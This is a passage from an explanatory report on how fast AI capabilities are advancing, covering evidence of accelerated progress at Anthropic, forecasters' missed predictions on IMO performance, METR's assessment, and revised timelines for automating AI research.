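There is reasonably good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and much weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years at the old rate. If it keeps doubling every year, they will bring as much as about 20 years at the old rate. A line that bends once, around October 2025, is compatible with both scenarios.

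### Panels and revised forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 subject experts about AI and other risks. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The forecasters' median answer was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that level in July 2025. The forecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

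*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that, across four AI benchmarks, the forecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The four questions were closely related, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. The result is still evidence against relying on forecasters' general skill when a trend is moving quickly.

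METR's November assessment surprised even people who had expected fast progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Several forecasters then sharply changed their predicted dates. A later post by Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Members of the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

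The median date moved by three years after one assessment, so it was never very well supported. The new date depends on the feedback continuing to strengthen, and small differences in how fast it strengthens can shift the date years earlier or later.

The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lifland says that if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with data from inside the companies and finds that it overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Lifland's assessment depends on how fast benchmark scores rise and how much of that rise METR attributes to AI, while Naam's depends on how often an agent finishes work that a researcher actually wanted done.
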